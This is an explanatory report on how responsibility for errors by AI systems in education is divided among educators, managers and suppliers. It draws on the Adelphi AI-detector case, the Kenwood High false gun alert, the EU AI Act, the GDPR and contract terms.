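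The professor thought they were submitting an accusation for someone else to judge, but the officer, in the notice, treated it as a judgment the professor had already made. Each could point to the other as the person who had found Newby responsible.

A second reviewer normally makes an error less likely, but not if both reviewers rely on each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that one careful reviewer would catch 70 of 100 false accusations. Two careful reviewers who each catch 70% independently would let only 9 through. If each assumes the other is doing the real checking and so catches only 20%, 64 would get through, more than twice the 30 that one careful reviewer would miss, and the students would still see two signatures.

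Newby appealed on 5 December, complaining of not having had a fair hearing or an adviser. Two days later, the officer who had issued the notice rejected the appeal, stating that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and concluded that the professor's evidence and reasoning met their standards.

That review is the best evidence that somebody besides the professor had assessed the accusation. In court, Adelphi argued that rational evidence supported its decisions and that only its Code of Academic Integrity applied, not its Code of Conduct, which promises students an adviser of their choice. New York courts give private universities broad discretion over discipline and ask only whether they acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow their own rules, so Adelphi did not have to prove that AI had written the essay.

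On 28 January 2026, the court annulled the finding and the rejection of the appeal. It held that the professor's email had at least weakened the accusation on which everything else depended. It also held that the Code of Conduct did apply, so Newby should have had an adviser, and that the officer had failed to consider the results from the other two detectors. Marber concluded that letting the same officer decide the appeal deprived Newby of a meaningful one.

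The ruling does not establish who or what wrote the essay, or how reliable Turnitin's detector is. The email can also be read more narrowly than the court read it, because the professor criticised the procedure without saying the accusation was wrong. Even on that reading, the professor had not intended the report to be the university's final decision.

At least three people or groups could have stopped the error. The professor could have looked for other evidence before filing the report, the officer could have weighed Newby's objections before issuing the notice, and whoever designed the procedure could have specified who makes the finding. Newby bore most of the consequences, and lived with the finding for almost 14 months and had to sue to remove it. The court ordered Adelphi to expunge the record and rescind the sanction, but did not grant Newby's request for reimbursement of tuition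 and fees. The order imposed nothing on the professor or the officer, and Turnitin was not a party to the case.

### Kenwood High School

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, officials recognised the mistake almost immediately, but armed police still came. The Virginia security company Omnilert supplies software that searches footage from the district's existing cameras for objects resembling guns. Company staff review possible sightings before passing them to the district, according to *What is Omnilalert?*, a Newsweek overview of the case (Matthews, 2026).

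On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with friends outside the school after football practice when the software flagged what he was holding. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of the events that followed.

| Time | Event | Who knew there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert | Nobody in the district's safety office yet |
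| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police facilitator review the alert and cancel it | The three reviewers, and anyone who has read the cancellation |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct | The same people, but not the principal |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives | The same people, but apparently not the officer |

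Officers pointed guns at the students, made them kneel, and handcuffed and searched them, according to the lawsuit four of the students later filed. The officers found no weapon.

Eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's report, and another six before the first officer arrived. During that time, people in the school district and the police department knew there was no threat. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, five people from the school system and ten from the police had received the notification.

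The inspector general's report describes how the principal missed the cancellation. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. On a phone, zooming in on the student's hand could make a user overlook the later text cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators of noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who said they had already cleared the school grounds.

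The failure began with the handover from the district's reviewers to the principal. The reviewers cancelled the alert and the system sent out the cancellation, but nothing required the principal to confirm having seen it. The district said that principals received alerts only "for awareness purposes" and that it expected administrators with concerns to contact the central safety office. The principal therefore had the image and a police officer's phone number, but no assigned role in judging the alert.

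The handover to the police made matters worse because the description of the danger changed. By the time an officer arrived, a computer's guess about an object in a student's hand had become a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which gave the officer much more reason to draw a gun. The inspector general also found that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

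Investigators could not verify that the district had trained its principals before switching the system on. Officials said it had, but provided no attendance logs. According to the report, the district held only a few meetings about the alerts and gave no individual training. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train executive staff and police twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had already retrained all administrators.

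The report found no racial bias in the alert because the software analyzes moving objects and does not take race or gender into account. It said the position and angle of Allen's hand, not the bag alone, had set off the alert. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still suspects bias. His grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police on white students. The finding about the software doesn't answer that question. It also doesn't entirely rule out bias in the software, since a program that ignores race can still make more errors for some groups than for others. Comparing false alerts across groups of students would be a better test.

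Allen was in therapy when the report came out, and avoided the benches where the police had found the group.

### A system that worked as intended

School officials said at the time that Omnilert was working as intended. The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that the company called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. According to Matthews, Omnilert maintains that the software detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review.

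This defence has some merit, because guns are so rare in schools that any detector sensitive enough to be useful will produce many false alerts. According to the inspector general, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required anyone to notify the police. Of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would therefore reach the district, and fewer than four would require a call to the police. The students claim in their lawsuit that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. That goes further than the inspector general did, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

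These figures also show how misleading a confidence score can be. According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90% that evening, which might reasonably have terrified a principal who saw it. A principal who also knew that fewer than one alert in a hundred required the police would have had good reason to phone the safety office first.

The defence sets too low a standard. If the software's only task is to forward possible threats for review, no number of false alerts can count as a failure. This is a stronger form of Nissenbaum's "bug" barrier, because the error no longer counts even as a bug. The defence also leaves out the supplier's own reviewers, who looked at the image and sent it on. The district was paying $560,000 a year for that monitoring, but its public explanation of how Omnilert works described alerts as going straight from the software to the district's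 own safety staff.

For the district, too, "working as intended" was accurate only for the first two minutes. The software, the reviewers and the cancellation all worked, but a system for keeping students safe also includes the people who receive the messages. If the district judges each part separately, it can find that every part worked even though police pointed guns at students who were eating chips.

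The principal only partly fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone. A week later, the district promised reminders and training so that staff would "fully understand and follow established protocols", which implied that someone was at fault for not following them. Its statement did not mention the design of the text messages or how many people received them, which were matters for the district and the supplier. But the principal shares the blame because, unlike an operator who gets control of a failing machine at the last second, the principal had real control over the outcome. The alert was 13 minutes old, and a conversation with the safety office would have resolved it.

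In November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), a press release from the civil rights group representing them, blames "a chain of human failures" by the supplier's staff, the principal and the police. The students accuse the police of unlawful stops and searches, school officials of lacking adequate procedures, and Omnilert of negligence. They want damages and a court order stopping the district from using such systems until it has better ways to verify alerts, communicate cancellations and train staff. None of these claims has yet been tested at trial.

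The plaintiffs allege that officials introduced the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", according to Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*. On the present evidence, that is an overstatement, because the district had a protocol that produced a correct cancellation within two minutes. The inspector general made the narrower and better supported criticism that the procedures allowed somebody to pass a cancelled alert to the police as if it were still active.

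Omnilert said it was reviewing the lawsuit and was "truly sorry for the fear" the students and their families had experienced, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), a summary of press coverage. According to the complaint, Kenwood still uses the system.

### No one responsible, or several people

Someone could argue that nobody was responsible for what happened at Kenwood. The designers built a detector that was bound to make some errors. The supplier's reviewers forwarded an image that looked to them like it showed a gun, and the district's reviewers correctly cancelled the alert. The principal thought there might be a gun outside the school and told a police officer. The police went to look for an armed person because they had heard there was one. On this view, everybody acted reasonably given what they believed, and the harm came from how their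 actions combined.

Thompson's questions show why this argument is weak. Acting reasonably on a false belief excuses a person only if they could not reasonably have been expected to correct it, and most of the people involved had some chance to do so.

| Who | What might have prevented the armed response | What might excuse them |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's reviewers | Rejecting the image | They may have to forward doubtful images |
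| District officials who set the rules | Sending alerts to fewer people, or requiring principals to confirm cancellations | They had told administrators whom to contact |
| The principal | Checking whether the alert was still active | The phone display could hide the cancellation, and training was thin |
| The school resource officer | Asking whether the safety office had confirmed the threat | A principal had reported a possible gun |
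| The police department | Checking the report with its own facilitator | Delay could be fatal if the gun were real |

Some of these excuses are better than others. Reviewers who see a blurred image have a difficult task, and the police can't spend long verifying a report of a gun. The officials who set the rules had the most time to think and were in the best position to foresee the problem.

Overlooking a text message was a freak event for the principal, but the district had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and should have seen such a mistake as almost inevitable. Suppose, for illustration, that the district had received 3,000 alerts and that each went to 15 people, giving 45,000 opportunities for someone to miss a cancellation and call the police. Even if recipients did so only once in every 10,000 times, the district should have expected four or five such calls. This is why the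 ignorance that partly excuses one recipient is a poor excuse for the officials who decided how many recipients there would be.

The same reasoning applies at Adelphi. The professor has a partial excuse in not knowing how the integrity office would treat the report, but could have called to find out. The officer has less of an excuse, having had both Newby's objections and the conflicting detector results. If the procedure did treat a professor's report as a finding unless the student objected again, the people who wrote or approved it could have foreseen that some mistaken accusations would go unexamined.

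So in both cases it is more accurate to say that several people were responsible than that nobody was. Moral responsibility, unlike money for damages, does not have to be divided among the people involved. If two people each ignore a fire alarm that either could have reported, the second person's silence does not make the first person's more excusable. The view that nobody was responsible is appealing partly because people assume that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so that each additional person leaves less for the others. Researchers built this assumption into the scales used in some experiments on human–AI teams.

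As far as the public record shows, no one at Kenwood knew both that the alert was a mistake and that police were on their way. That explains why nobody stepped in at 7:20, but it does not excuse whoever set up the process so that no one would have both facts.

The claim that no one is responsible is more plausible when investigators cannot establish what went wrong. Omnilert faces a second lawsuit, over the opposite kind of error. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a 16-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. A student injured in the attack alleges that the software was running but failed to detect the gun. That student is suing both Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system, Matthews reports, and argues that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and a weapon's visibility limit detection.

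At Kenwood, people left timestamped messages, including one saying there was no threat. At Antioch, the system missed the gun, so there was no alert for anyone to review, cancel or forward. To decide who could have prevented that failure, a court may have to work out whether a better model would have recognised the gun from that camera, whether a different camera position would have been enough, and who knew about the limitation before the shooting.

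## What law and contracts assign to schools and suppliers

Laws and contracts can settle part of a dispute like the Antioch lawsuit in advance by stating who must test a system, explain its limits and supervise its use. A school can pay a supplier to do much of this work, but a contract does not remove a duty that the law places on the school. In that case, the student can still hold the school accountable if the supplier does the work badly.

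### Educational uses that the EU treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties mainly to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. When a school buys software, the supplier is normally the provider and the school is the deployer.

A university that builds its own system is both its supplier and its user. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes how a British medical school in the 1980s developed a program to sort applications, using its past admissions decisions as examples. The program reproduced the earlier selectors' bias against women and people from immigrant backgrounds. Under today's Act, such a school would have no separate supplier to share its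 duties with.

The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. In education, these are systems intended to decide on admission or assign students to institutions, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education they should receive, or detect forbidden behaviour during tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultation document, classifies common products as inside or outside these categories.

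| Use | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing grades for tests that count towards a final mark | Yes | Affects the student's formal results |
| Recommending a beginner or an advanced class | Yes | Affects the level of education |
| Watching for cheating during an exam | Yes | Monitors behaviour in a test |
| Giving feedback on practice exercises | No | Supports learning without grading it |
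| Checking submitted essays for plagiarism | No | Involves no live monitoring of a test |
| Watching corridors for bullying | No | Has no academic purpose |
| Averaging marks already given | No, exempt | Performs a narrow procedural task |

Placement software is high-risk under the Act even though educators may override it, because it could still send students to the wrong class. The Act exempts systems that have little influence on decisions, unless they profile individuals. A supplier can't avoid the rules by dividing a product into modules, because the European Commission would treat modules that jointly influence a decision as a single system.

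These categories leave out some of the decisions that have gone most visibly wrong. An AI detector that a lecturer runs on coursework would probably not be high-risk under the reasoning applied to plagiarism checks, although a false accusation over an essay can harm a student as much as one over an exam. Cameras used to detect guns would probably also fall outside the education category, like those used to detect bullying.

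An early-warning system could be high-risk or not, depending on how it is used. The draft excludes software that tracks students' engagement and progress to inform their teachers, and a dropout score that prompts a counsellor to call resembles that kind of software. If a college used the same score to decide who could move up to the next course, the system would be high-risk. A formula that just adds up points for absences may not count as an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output.

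One exemption proposed in the draft is hard to defend. It would cover an AI system that an online exam supervisor uses to confirm or reject an existing suspicion of cheating, on the grounds that the system only improves a completed human judgment. But the supervisor has not yet decided whether to report the student, and an AI finding of unusual keystrokes may turn a vague suspicion into an accusation. Analysing one student's typing for signs of cheating also looks like profiling, which would rule out the exemption.

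### What suppliers and schools will have to do

The duties for high-risk educational systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and the new start date for the duties is 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. A school that signs a three-year contract in early 2027 will therefore still be using the software when the duties begin.

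*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the amended wording. Providers must assess risks throughout a system's life, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and consider the effects on people under 18. They must test the system before selling it and correct it if it later fails to comply.

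They must also supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions must describe how well the system performs for particular groups. The Act doesn't prescribe a measure of accuracy, so the supplier of the illustrative early-warning system might still advertise its 83.5% accuracy without giving the rates of missed dropouts and false flags that a school needs.

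Both the provider and the deployer have duties for human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, although awareness may not be enough to prevent it. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the role. A school counsellor lacks authority if they need the principal's permission to disregard a flag, and arguably lacks support if they have a hundred flags to review and no time set aside to do it.

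Schools have several further duties as deployers:

- They must follow the instructions for use and monitor how the system works.
- Where they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative.
- If the system appears to present a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.
- They must tell students that they are subject to a high-risk system that makes or assists decisions about them.

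Public schools, and private ones that provide a public service, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must state who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the system and how students can complain. The Omnibus allows schools to refer to relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

High-risk systems must automatically log events. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A dispute over a mark can easily last longer than that, as Newby's case against Adelphi did, so a school that deletes its logs after six months may lose evidence it needs.

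The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Now they need only take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. Legislators thought the stricter duty did not suit every organisation, especially small ones. The separate requirement for competent and trained overseers still applies to high-risk systems. A general webinar on AI might satisfy the weaker duty but would hardly qualify a lecturer to oversee exam-marking software.

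The Act imposes these duties on organisations and explicitly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It does not specify whether a principal, an exams officer or a teacher should carry out each duty. A school can therefore have its legal duties fully set out and still not know which member of staff should have prevented an error.

### When a school becomes the provider

According to the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a school takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

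Changing a system's purpose is probably the easiest way to become its provider by accident. Suppose a university licenses a general-purpose chatbot to help staff write emails. A department then gives it a marking scheme and uses its proposed marks for final exams. The university has changed the chatbot's purpose to evaluating learning outcomes, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must test the system, document it and write instructions for its own lecturers.

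The chatbot's original supplier would normally have to help the university. Under the Omnibus, this includes providing adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. But the supplier does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the licence could therefore leave the university with all of the provider's duties and little of the information it needs to fulfil them. A manager should read that part of the licence before a department starts marking with the chatbot.

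A modification is substantial only if the provider did not plan for it in the original compliance assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A school that makes an ordinary adjustment, such as moving an early-warning cut-off within a range the supplier has tested, would probably remain a deployer, but it might not if it retrained the model on its own disciplinary records.

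Contracts have a limited effect on this allocation. A school that puts its own name on a supplier's high-risk system can agree with the supplier to divide the obligations differently. The Act contains no similar wording for a school that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose.

### Decisions without meaningful human involvement

Data protection law applies now, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a university place would have such an effect, while inviting a student to meet a counsellor probably would not. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation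 that relies on a contract or consent must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every output as a formality. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

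Suppose a college uses software to decide which 410 applicants to reject, and four admissions officers have two hours each to review the list. That gives them about 70 seconds per applicant. If opening and reading an application takes ten minutes, the officers can't be considering all the relevant data. Their signatures would not make these decisions meaningfully human, even if the college's policy left them completely free to disagree with the software.

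The law may also treat the supplier as making the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving the agency's score. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a company that scores university applicants could be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR if admissions staff almost always follow its scores, even though the university formally issues the decisions.

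The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. The UK now permits significant automated decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, as long as people receive information about the decision and can comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

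A school in the EU needs one of the three exceptions before it can automate a significant decision, while a British school using ordinary attendance and grade data mainly needs the safeguards. In either system, a school that claims a person made the decision must be able to show that the person had a real part in it.

California's privacy regulations set a more detailed test of human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets this test, a business that uses the technology for a significant decision must, from January 2027, give notice beforehand and, with some exceptions, let people opt out, among other duties. Significant decisions include admissions, the award of credentials, suspensions and expulsions. But the regulations cover only for-profit businesses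 above certain thresholds, so they do not apply directly to public school districts or most universities.

### Powers that officials must exercise themselves

If a statute gives a power to a particular official, public law also requires that official to genuinely exercise it, whether or not personal data is involved. In England, for example, statute gives the head teacher of a state-maintained school the power to exclude a pupil. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for UK public bodies, describes two ways that relying on an algorithm could make the use of such a power unlawful.

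Officials fetter their discretion if they follow a policy so rigidly that they no longer consider the individual case. A head teacher would do this by excluding every pupil who scored above 80 on the school's own behaviour software, without considering anything else. Officials improperly delegate their discretion if they let someone else make the decision when legislation does not expressly or implicitly allow it. A head teacher who adopted every exclusion that a supplier's software recommended could be doing this.

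Both rules allow a cut-off. In 1970 the House of Lords upheld a government policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25. The British Oxygen Company had spent millions on gas cylinders but received no grant for them because each cost about £20. The judges held that officials may follow a rule if they remain willing to listen to someone with something new to say. A school could likewise adopt a score of 80 as its normal threshold if the head teacher would consider evidence that the software had confused two pupils.

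The official who signs a decision may not be the one who made it. In 1970, an English court quashed a housing minister's refusal to let a company dig for gravel on farmland. The minister had refused because the agriculture ministry objected, and his policy was to refuse in such cases unless that ministry withdrew its objection. The court held that this left the real decision to the agriculture minister, when it was the housing minister's to make. An algorithm's recommendation could have the same role as that objection if a head teacher always waited for it and then followed it.

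Zerilli and colleagues conclude that uncritical reliance on an algorithm "probably amounts to a breach" of these rules. They are right to be cautious, because they found little legal attention to automation bias in the six other countries they examined, and their comparison covered policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare but not education. Many private schools and universities also fall outside these rules when they make ordinary contractual decisions.

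The guide recommends barring people from interfering with tasks that a machine performs much better, because they could make the results worse. A school can follow that advice when software adds up absences, since no statute requires a head teacher to add them up. But the school cannot bar the head teacher from rejecting a recommended exclusion unless the law allows the software to make the decision.

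### Houston's secret formula

American public employees can challenge a similar failure as a denial of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment when the government takes away a protected interest such as a job. *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court opinion, concerned an algorithm that neither the teachers nor their employer could check.

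The district rated teachers with EVAAS, a value-added model owned by the software company SAS. Value-added models estimate how much a teacher contributed to students' test results. In a simplified, invented example, a class is expected to average 70 based on its earlier results but averages 66, so the teacher's estimate is −4. If the class list wrongly included five students from another class, that estimate might be wrong. A teacher who sees only the final rating cannot tell whether it resulted from the lesson plans or the list.

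SAS kept its software and algorithms secret even from the district. The district acknowledged that it neither audited the scores nor paid anyone else to do so, and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. The union's expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much more access than a teacher would. Correcting a mistake in one score meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which cost extra and could change other teachers' ratings.

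Judge Stephen Smith rejected the claim that the ratings were too irrational to be constitutional, because governments may pursue legitimate aims with imprecise methods. He let the claim of unfair procedure proceed because teachers without access to the data and calculations had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct, and could lose their jobs because of an error. If a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, Smith thought the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy of using it for such decisions, not to make SAS reveal its trade secrets.

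The ruling let that claim go to trial, so it was not a final judgment against the district. The parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to end teachers' contracts as long as the scores could not be verified, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

The case shows that a supplier's right to secrecy can create a legal problem for the school. Even though SAS could keep its formula secret, the district could not necessarily continue using the results to dismiss teachers. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned jobs in which teachers had a protected interest. A public school student facing suspension also has due process rights, but a student who is only invited to meet a counsellor would have a much weaker claim.

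### Disclaimers, indemnities and missing terms

Suppliers often use disclaimers to limit their responsibility. Turnitin warns that its AI detector may misidentify both human and machine writing, and that its result "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". This advice is sensible, and a lecturer who ignores it has little excuse. But it does not specify what other evidence would be enough, so a lecturer could claim to have followed it by combining the score with a feeling that the essay was too polished.

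A warning also doesn't prevent the misuse it describes. The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to manage the risk of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and providing information is only one of the measures they must consider. A supplier could, for example, require users to record other evidence before exporting a detector's result. Detectors for coursework probably aren't high-risk, so a university that wants this feature may have to negotiate for it.

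An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, such as the cost of a lawsuit. Suppose a university pays a supplier $40,000 a year, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. If a software defect leads to a false accusation that costs the university $300,000, the university must pay $260,000 even with a valid indemnity. Without the limit, it might recover the whole amount, but it would still have to correct the student's record, because an indemnity covers only money.

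Other terms could give schools the information and help they need to meet their own duties. The periods in these examples are illustrative.

| Term | What a school could ask for | What the term cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Error-rate disclosure | Rates of false flags and missed cases, including for relevant groups of students | Show that the rates will be the same at this school |
| Audit rights | Permission for the school or an independent expert to test the system and publish the results | Provide staff with the skill to test it |
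| Notice of model changes | 30 days' notice and new test results before an update | Correct decisions based on the earlier version |
| Cooperation in appeals | Logs and an explanation of a disputed output within ten working days | Decide whether the student is right |
| Indemnity | Payment for losses that defects in the system cause | Transfer the school's duty to the student |

When a supplier processes personal data on a school's behalf, the GDPR requires a contract that lets the school audit the supplier's compliance with data protection duties. Such an audit might reveal who can read students' essays. The right does not clearly extend to investigating how often a detector is wrong, so a separate clause on accuracy is safer.

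Schools may struggle to get such terms. The Federation of American Scientists warns that many districts lack the capacity to evaluate suppliers' claims or negotiate protective contracts, and proposes state procurement rules and technical assistance. Large suppliers can also impose their own conditions. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that members of Congress asked regulators in December 2026 to investigate Google after the company said that districts opting out of its AI features would lose access to its search engine.

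Standard contract terms could help schools that have little bargaining power. The American Federation of Teachers, a union, wrote an addition to school contracts that Microsoft accepted in September 2026 and Anthropic later adopted. It bans training AI models on student or educator data, requires suppliers to report data breaches within 72 hours, and lets schools end the contract and seek damages if the supplier breaks the terms. A Microsoft executive told Keierleber that about two dozen districts had expressed interest.

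Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for limits on AI in schools, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" because they did not adequately address AI's effects on learning and well-being. That seems too dismissive of terms a district can enforce. But the protections Keierleber describes mostly cover privacy and emotionally manipulative chatbots, so a school that wants to know how often a risk flag is wrong would need further terms.

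### Who can control or test a closed system

Suppliers have good reasons to resist responsibility for every decision made with their products. Turnitin cannot know that a tutor helped with an essay or that a lecturer has looked at no other evidence. The supplier of an early-warning system does not enter the school's attendance records, set its counsellors' caseloads or call the students. If suppliers had to pay for every harmful decision, however schools used their products, careful schools would probably pay higher prices to cover the mistakes of careless ones.

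Schools can reply that they did not make many of the important choices and cannot inspect them. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that others have often made these choices before an organisation deploys a system, and that the effects may appear only when people use it. Houston's school district, for example, could not have found an error in SAS's code from the instructions.

A school can measure some of a detector's errors without seeing its code. With permission, a university could run the detector on 300 student essays written before AI chatbots became widely available in late 2022. Any essay the detector attributed to AI would almost certainly be a false positive. If the true false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of no false positives in 300 independent essays would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a result of zero would be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1% for similar essays. Even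 at 1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 20 of every 2,000 honest essays.

This test may misstate the detector's error rate, because current students may write differently from earlier ones and the supplier may have used similar old essays to develop the detector. It also doesn't measure how many AI-written essays the detector misses. An update could change the error rate, so the university needs notice of changes as well as permission to test.

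The schools' argument is stronger when one student wants to know why the system flagged their work. The university might establish that the detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of essays and still not know whether this essay is one of them. It can look for drafts or talk to the student on its own, but the supplier may be the only one who can tell whether a faulty update affected the result. If the contract doesn't require the supplier to investigate, the university may have to decide the appeal without that information.

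## How to divide duties among educators, managers and system designers

A university that must decide an appeal without the supplier's logs cannot do so properly. School staff can also be given duties they cannot properly perform, because the law mostly lets schools decide which staff member performs each duty. If a school divides these duties badly, the person who answers for an error may be someone who could not have prevented it.

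### Four tests for placing a duty

Before giving someone a duty to prevent an error, a school can ask whether that person can change the outcome, knows enough to recognise the error, and has the authority and time to act. It can also ask whether anyone has the standing to question them afterwards.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set similar conditions for people who oversee AI systems. An overseer needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. They must also know enough about the situation, have control over their own actions (including the ability to stay attentive) and want to reduce the risk. For a tool that recommends university applicants, an overseer may have enough causal power without controlling the software if they can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider.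 But Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, and an admissions officer's ability to raise objections is also a pseudo-option if nobody reads them.

On their account, power, knowledge and self-control are also enough to make a person morally responsible. So largely the same conditions make oversight effective and blame fair. A school that gives a duty to someone without the power or knowledge to perform it will fail to prevent the error and then blame the wrong person.

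The question about standing comes from Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires a forum. An engineer at a supplier may have the power, knowledge and time to correct a faulty risk score, but if the school has no right to question the supplier, the engineer answers to nobody outside the company.

### When a role fails a test

Suppose a university makes its lecturers answer for the reliability of its AI detector. One lecturer receives 60 honest essays in a term. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest essays has a 33% chance of flagging exactly one of the 60, and a detector that wrongly flags 4% has a 22% chance. A lecturer who discovers one false flag has therefore learned almost nothing about which detector the university has. Across 6,000 honest essays, the first detector would produce about 60 false flags and the second about 240, so a manager could tell them apart with the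 test on old essays described earlier.

The lecturer can still answer for how they handled a flagged essay, such as whether they asked the student for drafts. The manager should answer for the detector's error rate, because only the manager can measure it and stop using the detector if the rate is too high.

The other tests fail in equally ordinary ways.

| Missing condition | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
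| Power | Counsellors answer for how many future dropouts the system misses | Make whoever sets the cut-off answer |
| Knowledge | Lecturers answer for a detector's error rate | Make the manager measure it and answer for it |
| Authority | A counsellor needs the principal's signature to close a flag | Let the counsellor close it, or make the principal answer |
| Time | A counsellor has a hundred flags and no hours set aside | Reduce the flags, add staff, or make the manager answer for the backlog |
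| A forum | The consultant who configured the system has left | Give the duty to an employee who can check the settings |

When someone lacks what they need to carry out a duty, every remedy either provides it or moves the duty to someone who already has it. Moving the duty often takes fewer resources, and managers may resist it for that reason.

A duty without real power may also change how people see their own part in a failure. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a system that crashed a drone. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker connection between themselves and the crash than those who had one. These results describe how participants felt, not how well they performed, but a counsellor who believes that their review changes nothing has little reason to review carefully.

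### The responsibility matrix

Organisations often record who does what in a responsibility matrix, a table with tasks as rows, roles as columns and a letter in each cell. Project managers call it a RACI matrix, after the initials of the four types of involvement. The *responsible* person does the work and the *accountable* person answers for it. Those *consulted* give their views before the decision, and those *informed* hear about it. When a school sets the cut-off for its early-warning system, for example, a data specialist could be responsible for working out the options and the principal accountable for the choice, with the counsellors consulted and the teachers informed.

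Several people can be responsible for a task, but by convention only one can be accountable for it. This rule is meant to prevent confusion like that at Adelphi University over who had made the finding, and it means a parent knows whom to ask.

*HADA* (2025), a proposed design for keeping AI tools in line with an organisation's aims, includes a matrix of responsibilities for a system that decides on loans. One row covers setting the target that the tool should optimise, a choice that organisations can easily leave to the designers without noticing. In that row, one role is accountable, another is responsible and two are informed, but none is consulted. The matrix is only an illustration, and the paper notes that such assignments differ between organisations. If a school copied that row for a tool that predicts dropout, it would decide what counts as dropping out without consulting a counsellor.

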